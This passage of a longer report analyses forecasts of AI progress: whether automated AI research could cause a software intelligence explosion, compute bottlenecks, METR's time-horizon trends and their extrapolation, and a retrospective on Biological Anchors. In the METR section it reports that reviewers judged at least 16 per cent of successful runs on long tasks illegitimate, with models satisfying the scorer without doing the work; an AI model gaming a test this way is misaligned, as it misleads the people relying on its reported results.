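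The sign is less decisive than it looks in this example, for two reasons. First, an infinite level is impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point before year ten, and it doesn't show when. Second, the software improves about a thousandfold in ten years even in the slowing case, so someone who mainly worries about that much improvement within a decade has reason to worry whether progress speeds up or slows down.

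If λ − β is 0.5, the level becomes infinite after two years instead of ten. A higher starting rate shortens the time in proportion, and the rate might well jump when AI takes over the research, because developers could then run far more AI researchers than they have human researchers today.

### Returns to research in software

Growth speeds up if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

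They explain it with a toy model. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, compared with two months for the first. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting shorter and the model's efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. The boundary between the two outcomes is r = 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

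Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, provided that human and AI effort have the same effect. When software has improved at a steady rate, r is roughly the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software improved by 40 per cent a year while effort grew by 20 per cent, r would be about 2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey this and other methods in *Estimating Idea Production* and warn that the estimates depend heavily on how effort and results are measured. Researchers have measured effort in dollars or full-time staff, and results in patents or productivity.

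Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had made for several kinds of software. For computer vision, Epoch compared the yearly fall in the compute needed to train image-recognition systems with the growth in the number of researchers in the field.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90 per cent range: 0.8 to 2.4) |
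| Reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision and add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch suggests an r at least as high for language models. They conclude that r is probably above 1. But the range for computer vision includes values well below 1, and it would be wider if the number of researchers is a poor measure of effort. Epoch also measured the cost of training a system, whereas the toy model depends on the cost of running one.

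A larger problem with counting only researchers is that laboratories were also buying far more chips during these years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from experiments on those chips. According to a forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), software at AI laboratories improved at a rate of about 1.1 a year, while staff grew at 0.85 and compute at 1.3. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3. But if compute accounts for two thirds of research input, automating the researchers speeds up only the remaining third, and the effective return falls by a factor of about three, to well below 1. The same figures can therefore give a return above or below 1, depending on how much research depends on chips.

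Progress could still be fast at first if the return, r, were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Whether more researchers can make up for a lack of chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can keep raising its research output by adding researchers, who might design experiments more carefully or choose them better. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling however many researchers the laboratory adds, because they need chips to test their ideas.

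Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress would become explosive with fixed hardware. In the notation of the growth equation, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β.
- If σ equals 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as software improves.

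They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each laboratory's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during these years. If laboratories responded by shifting their spending towards compute, then compute and staff are substitutes. In this first version, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), well above 1.

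Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models. Research then depends on how many such experiments a laboratory can afford, and these became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew so quickly. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

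Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and their data are weak. Their only source for research compute was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every firm and year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an Epoch estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the definitions may differ. The method uses only changes, so a wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

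Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips, partly because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. This argument works if small experiments are good enough, but Whitfill and Wu explain in a footnote that it fails if experiments have to be close in size to the newest models. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the laboratory train a model with twice the effective compute, so the laboratory can run no more experiments near the size of its newest model than before. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models, which a laboratory could test directly.

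### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of runaway growth in the economy as a whole. He defines the singularity as a boundary after which economic growth rises sharply because of advances in computing and AI.

His mechanism works even if AI does no research. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers stays constant, technical change makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software, is 1.25. Capital slowly takes over the work and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never changes. As with Whitfill and Wu, much depends on whether one input can replace another.

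Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. For example, productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it had been slowing. The share of income going to the owners of capital should also move towards 100 per cent. Four of the six predictions failed, according to the blog post. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the article, concludes from the tests that no singularity will arrive before 2100.

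Nordhaus's results count against scenarios in which the world economy was already starting to take off by the late 2010s, but they provide little evidence for or against scenarios that begin with automated AI research in a few laboratories. His data end before language models came into wide use, and automated research could speed up for months before it had any visible effect on national productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how AI might improve quickly at "narrow" tasks such as optimizing algorithms without becoming much better at the broader work that makes up most of the economy. Nordhaus's indicators might then never change, even while AI was speeding up its own development.

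### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad, whose doubts about runaway growth made him one of the three exceptions in the review by Bareis and colleagues, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach human level. He attacks the assumptions about what happens afterwards. The version he criticises says that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds that of people by several orders of magnitude. He has five objections:

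1. This is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest cannot shrink at all, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy, capital and the size of atoms.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

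Thorstad's evidence for the second objection is real but doesn't settle the matter, because the growth equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, and growth can speed up in spite of them. He cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Transistor counts therefore doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. Although semiconductors are a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, returns that high would produce an explosion if better chips could do the research on better chips without new factories. The need for new factories is a good reason to doubt that, but it is a bottleneck rather than a case of diminishing returns.

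The fifth objection depends on the scale of measurement. Thorstad cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time, so it's hard to say whether its progress is linear or exponential. The growth equation avoids this problem because it requires a measure of how much research the software can do rather than of its intelligence, though Thorstad could fairly answer that nobody has a good measure of research capacity either.

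*Rebooting the Singularity* replies by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. Defenders of the weak version argue that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety and has much better arguments behind it. This reply has some force, because the thousandfold improvement in ten years in the worked example's slowing case would matter a great deal without being an explosion. The paper also concedes something to Thorstad, who was arguing against the strong version.

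Thorstad's case is most convincing on premise 5, that the process will last. A well-known 1960 model of population growth, fitted to a period when growth was speeding up, had the number of people on Earth reaching infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI progress could also speed up and then level off, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Any estimate of r comes from the range of software that people have already explored, and r could fall later. Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, though he does not claim that one is impossible. They have not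 met that burden for premise 5.

### The evidence of 2026

AI systems now do enough research for economists to look at the loop itself, and Cunningham and colleagues have made a first attempt. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- r, the return to research;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI;
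- the response of AI capability to better software.

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the two responses multiply to 1 and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. While people do part of the work, a better model may raise research effort by less.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index. With r at 1, the acceleration continues only if each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

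Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with what AI companies report. Claude Opus 4.8, a model by the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI tools made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the 15 per cent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

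This calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate as high as tenfold and another, for small models, as low as 1.5-fold. If nothing else changes, the tenfold figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a fourfold uplift would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The 1.5-fold figure raises the threshold to about 42 per cent. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation organisation METR reported uplifts of only 1.4 to 2. Those would mean 2 to 4 per cent a point, which is too little under any of these estimates.

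An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 19 per cent, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to have been rising, and say it needs ongoing measurement.

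Other signs suggest that AI contributes more to research than it did. Anthropic compared how well people and its models make research decisions, and Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. Engineers may be producing longer code, and a laboratory may use more AI because it has become cheap.

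Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories that measure themselves. Their staff rate their own productivity, and their managers choose which figures to publish. A company might overstate the effect to impress investors, or hide it for fear of regulation. Sarma and colleagues expect individual laboratories to be reluctant to share such measurements, and suggest that the industry agree on a minimum that every laboratory would share.

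Forecasts reflect the difference between automating research and speeding it up. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record, gave 8 per cent. These forecasts were made nine months apart and concern different things, but they do not contradict each other, because an AI system could build its successor even if each new improvement took longer than the last.

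Visible acceleration would be a poor test of whether AI is amplifying its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that this amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be fast without it. If laboratories learn from each other's improvements, the field as a whole can pass the threshold for self-amplification while every laboratory remains below it, which a calculation based on one company's engineers would not detect.

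Laboratories could provide better measurements. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. To address the dispute over chips, they suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they also propose a much cheaper survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

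## How is a measured trend turned into a scenario?

Even with better measurements of AI research, an author would still have to turn them into a scenario. Authors who start from data usually take four steps. They choose an indicator, fit a curve to its past values, extend the curve, and translate the value it reaches into an event. Each step adds a premise that the data do not contain:

1. The indicator stands for whatever the scenario is about.
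2. The curve has a certain shape, such as steady doubling, and the years used to fit it are typical of the years to come.
3. Whatever drove the trend will keep driving it.
4. A certain value of the indicator is enough to bring about the event.

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known trend in AI, and extending them by a few years relies on all four premises. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) combined measured trends with a much more speculative target, and others have since checked some of its inputs.

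### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to make good trend lines. Scores on a harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR avoided this problem by grading every task according to how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, combined 66 very short tasks, the longer tasks in HCAST, and RE-Bench, a set of research problems that can take an expert eight hours. The paper estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

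METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the chance of success for tasks of each length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the fit uses the logarithm of the human time. The curve therefore has the form:

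P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For example, if h is one hour and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI models usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over very different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

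### From five hours to a month

Suppose an author wants to know when AI will be able to do a month of an engineer's work. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31 times as long and so almost exactly five doublings away (2^5 = 32). The date depends on how long a doubling takes, and METR published three estimates of that.

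| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The three dates differ by almost a year and a half, although they come from the same indicator and the same organisation. For the longest trend, METR had to combine two versions of its test because it had not rerun the oldest models on the new version.

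The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With the middle doubling time, the month-long horizon is reached at the start of 2028 from the low end of that interval and in April 2027 from the high end. Starting from a single model also assumes that the model lies on the trend, but it could have been unusually good or bad for its release date.

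METR fits an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. It found that this fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR does not use a logistic curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to include a ceiling, but it also means that METR could not have used the data to detect one a few years ahead.

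### Which years to fit

A shorter window picks up recent changes but has fewer models in it, so noise affects it more. A longer window is steadier but may average over two different periods. Statistics alone cannot settle which is better, because the right window depends on what caused the change and whether the cause will last.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* proposes a cause for the acceleration in time horizons, which grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year. The proposed cause is reinforcement learning, on which laboratories have been spending a growing share of their compute. Because that share cannot grow indefinitely, the paper argues that growth in time horizons should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the budget, probably in 2026 or 2027. A scenario based on this explanation would use the fast trend for about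 a year and then the slow one. But if AI has already begun to speed up AI research, even the fast trend could be too slow.

The first results of 2026 fit the faster trends better. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, about two and a half months after its predecessor. Starting from a horizon of 320 minutes, the slowest trend predicts about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and the fastest just under 10. METR measured about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) concluded that forecasts for 2026 made in mid-January already looked much too conservative about software engineering a month later.

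Neither result is conclusive. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could have been on any of the three trends. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously better. The trend is visible over several years but hard to see over one, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a window of one or two years.

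The same difficulty affects the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from 2023 to 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the measured acceleration is a return to the normal rate of progress.

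Outsiders cannot easily check which it is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect information that could help competitors. The assessment does bear on the third premise, that whatever drove the trend will continue. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but that it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the work and was not confident in this conclusion.

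### Where the measurements run out

The extrapolation's target is a horizon of 167 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the test suite behind these trends, so the target is about ten times the longest horizon METR could check with that suite.

METR has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot, and the best models now complete nearly every task in the suite. The January version had 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

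The measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as on progress in AI. When METR moved to the January version of its task suite, the horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the trend since 2023 became steeper, and the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks that the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

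In March 2026, METR also found a mistake in how its analysis used regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and those of older models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In the worked example, starting Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes instead of 320 would delay the month-long horizon by only one to two months. Extrapolations of exponential growth are much less sensitive to errors in the starting level than to errors in the growth rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, almost the same as before.

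Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate, meaning that the AI satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. Anyone who computes a horizon has to decide whether to count these runs as successes, as failures or not at all. The choice matters most for the newest models, which attempt the longest tasks.

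For late November 2026 the three trends give about 19, 36 and 90 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. This estimate fits the middle trend but does not confirm it, because Todd extrapolated it from Anthropic's capability index rather than deriving it from tests on tasks of that length.

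METR has since extended its tests, and on 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include tasks far longer than the old ones and others that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

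### Another test, another date

METR's suite is only one possible indicator. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different benchmark. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and finds that horizons double every 4.8 months. If this trend continues, the month-long horizon arrives in December 2026, earlier than on any of METR's trends.

The two tests' results differ much less on the rate of growth. A doubling time of 4.8 months is about 146 days, inside the range of 107 to 161 days that METR gave for its own trend since 2023. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. Growth looked exponential there too, but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable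 work to range over several orders of magnitude. So the claim that horizons double every few months has more support than any claim about what length of task AI can do at a given date, and a dated scenario needs both kinds of claim.

The 50 per cent threshold is also a choice. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50 per cent success does not address reliability at all, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success. In early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at that level, compared with at least 16 at 50 per cent. A fourfold gap equals two doublings, so using the 80 per cent threshold would move the three dates in the table to August 2029, May 2028 and August 2027. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken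 tasks could distort the result.

### Test tasks and real work

The last step turns a number into an event, such as "AI can replace an engineer for a month". METR itself warns against this. Unlike real work, its tasks have clear goals and scoring rules. A new employee could also attempt them without knowing the company's code, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge and on other people. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

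Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He says the tasks are unrealistic, since few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources, and that the people who provided the completion times were a small and biased sample. The second complaint matters less for the trend, because a bias distorts the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. A bias that varies with task length is quite possible, though, because METR timed so few people on the long tasks.

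AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

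Fitting METR's kind of curve to these four numbers gives a rough comparison. If the typical lengths in the two groups are three and six hours, the 50 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew from just under an hour in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's, although the horizon itself is far shorter. The 80 per cent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to about 17, whereas on METR's tests the two horizons rise together. At OpenAI, AI seems to have become much better at long tasks while still failing on many short ones. These estimates are uncertain because the curve is fitted to only two groups of tasks. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

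Naam uses fuller data from OpenAI and similar data from Google, and reaches the same conclusion about reliability. He finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and around 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolated benchmark figures are 33 and 41 times as long, and he calculates that the curve in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high. Part of the gap between the company and benchmark figures may come from how task length is measured. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so a task that counts as one hour at OpenAI might count as ten at METR. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. The benchmark figures are also estimates, because nobody has measured the newest models directly.

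A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the scenario. Closing it would take five more doublings, which would double the wait and move the date to April 2028 on the fastest trend and April 2031 on the slowest. But Naam says the gap is growing. If so, no fixed delay can convert a benchmark date into a date for real work, and the author needs a separate trend for that work. OpenAI's series covers seven months, which is too short to establish one.

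### What Biological Anchors calculated

In a report, Cotra asked when developers would have enough computation to train AGI. Cotra framed the question so that it could be answered from two quantities: how much computation AGI requires and how fast the available computation grows. This account follows Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Nobody could measure the first quantity, because nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Her central idea was that a machine as intelligent as a person might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. The amount of training also depends on how far ahead the machine must learn to plan, so she made separate estimates for planning over seconds, years and a period in between. The largest anchor was the computation done by the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Nematode worms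 account for so much of that total that she could ignore every other animal. She then weighted the anchors and combined them. On the ladder of support, the anchors are based on theory alone.

For the second quantity, the growth of effective compute, she had data on spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. The number of years until AGI becomes affordable is then:

years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

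Training GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. If AGI needs 10³⁵, effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. This calculation is cruder than her model, whose median date fell in the 2050s, but it shows that the result depends on the starting compute, the compute AGI needs and the growth rate.

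In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version that added the possibility of AI speeding up its own development. This theoretical premise, about a kind of feedback that economists are still trying to measure, moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### The input that failed

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against figures from Epoch AI, which by then had five more years of data. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. At the higher rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes less than 12 years instead of 22. With the new figures, the model's estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030, a larger shift than the theory of self-improvement had produced.

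Most of the error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, a factor of 1.3, while Epoch's figure was a factor of 3. Dividing their assumed total of 3.6 by 1.3 leaves about 2.8 for physical computation, which actually grew 3.6-fold (the match with the assumed total is a coincidence). Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributed to the error.

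| Inputs | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The measurement was careful, but it tracked progress towards a level of performance that the field had passed years before. Astral Codex Ten cites later research which found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is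 fastest on hard tasks, which include training the best language models.

The study's halving time of 16 months means a factor of about 1.7 a year, which Cotra lowered to 1.3. She sensibly reasoned that image recognition has a clear benchmark that many researchers could work on directly, and that progress would be slower towards a system nobody had yet built. But the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about three tenths of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress, and the difference between image classifiers and language models accounts for the rest.

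She had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model on which she had spent the least time. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this admission soon afterwards, though mostly to support another objection, that the whole model depended on computer chips continuing to improve. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model used single fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, so it gave dates as early as today's median forecasts a chance of less than 10 per cent.

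A sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time as in the table, could have shown in 2020 that this neglected number mattered a great deal. Sarma and colleagues now recommend such tests for all influential compute-based models, along with regular comparisons of their predictions with outcomes. The tests are still needed because the replacement figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Combined with Epoch's figure for growth in physical computation, the lowest estimate would lengthen the 12 years to 16, and the highest would shorten them to 8.

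### Were the anchors harmless?

So far, the anchors have caused less error than the measurement borrowed from image classifiers, although critics in 2020 mostly attacked the anchors, which looked like the weakest part of the report. At the assumed growth rate, misjudging the computation that AGI needs by a factor of 100 moves the date by less than four years. That estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to match the ten-year error from the wrong growth rate. The growth rate matters far more because the calculation is exponential. The ladder of support would have put the anchors below the image classifiers, since the anchors rest on theory and the classifiers provide at least a borrowed measurement, but it does not show how strongly the result depends on each premise.

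This verdict is provisional because nobody has built AGI or knows how much computation it takes. Astral Codex Ten finds the corrected model's date of 2030 believable by comparing it with other people's current forecasts. METR's data allow a partial test. AI models can now do most tasks that take people seconds, and AGI has not arrived, so the anchor for planning over seconds was too low. Astral Codex Ten adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

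Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method at the time. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected AGI sooner, because people would either succeed with existing methods or invent something that made the calculation irrelevant. His defenders think events have proved him right and that Astral Codex Ten is too kind to the report. They argue that averaging estimates helps only when each comes from sound reasoning, and that averaging absurd estimates does not make the result more reliable, even if their errors happen to cancel. If one anchor counts the brain activity of worms, they say, readers should doubt the reasoning that produced the others.

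The objection to the averaging is reasonable. An anchor's position in the middle is not evidence that it is sound, and because nobody knows what AGI requires, the middle anchor could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of 300,000. It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky's own reasoning did better. A forecast of "sooner than 2050" is much easier to get right than a specific date, and a forecaster can get it right for many reasons.

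The two sides also disagree about whether the invention Yudkowsky predicted has happened. Since 2024, laboratories have improved their models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and his defenders count this as such an invention. By one estimate, GPT-5 took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Astral Codex Ten describes the change as only a bend in the curve, too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One defender of Cotra estimates the gain at about two years of progress, which would explain only a fifth of the ten-year difference between the two growth rates.

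## How well grounded was the AI 2027 scenario?

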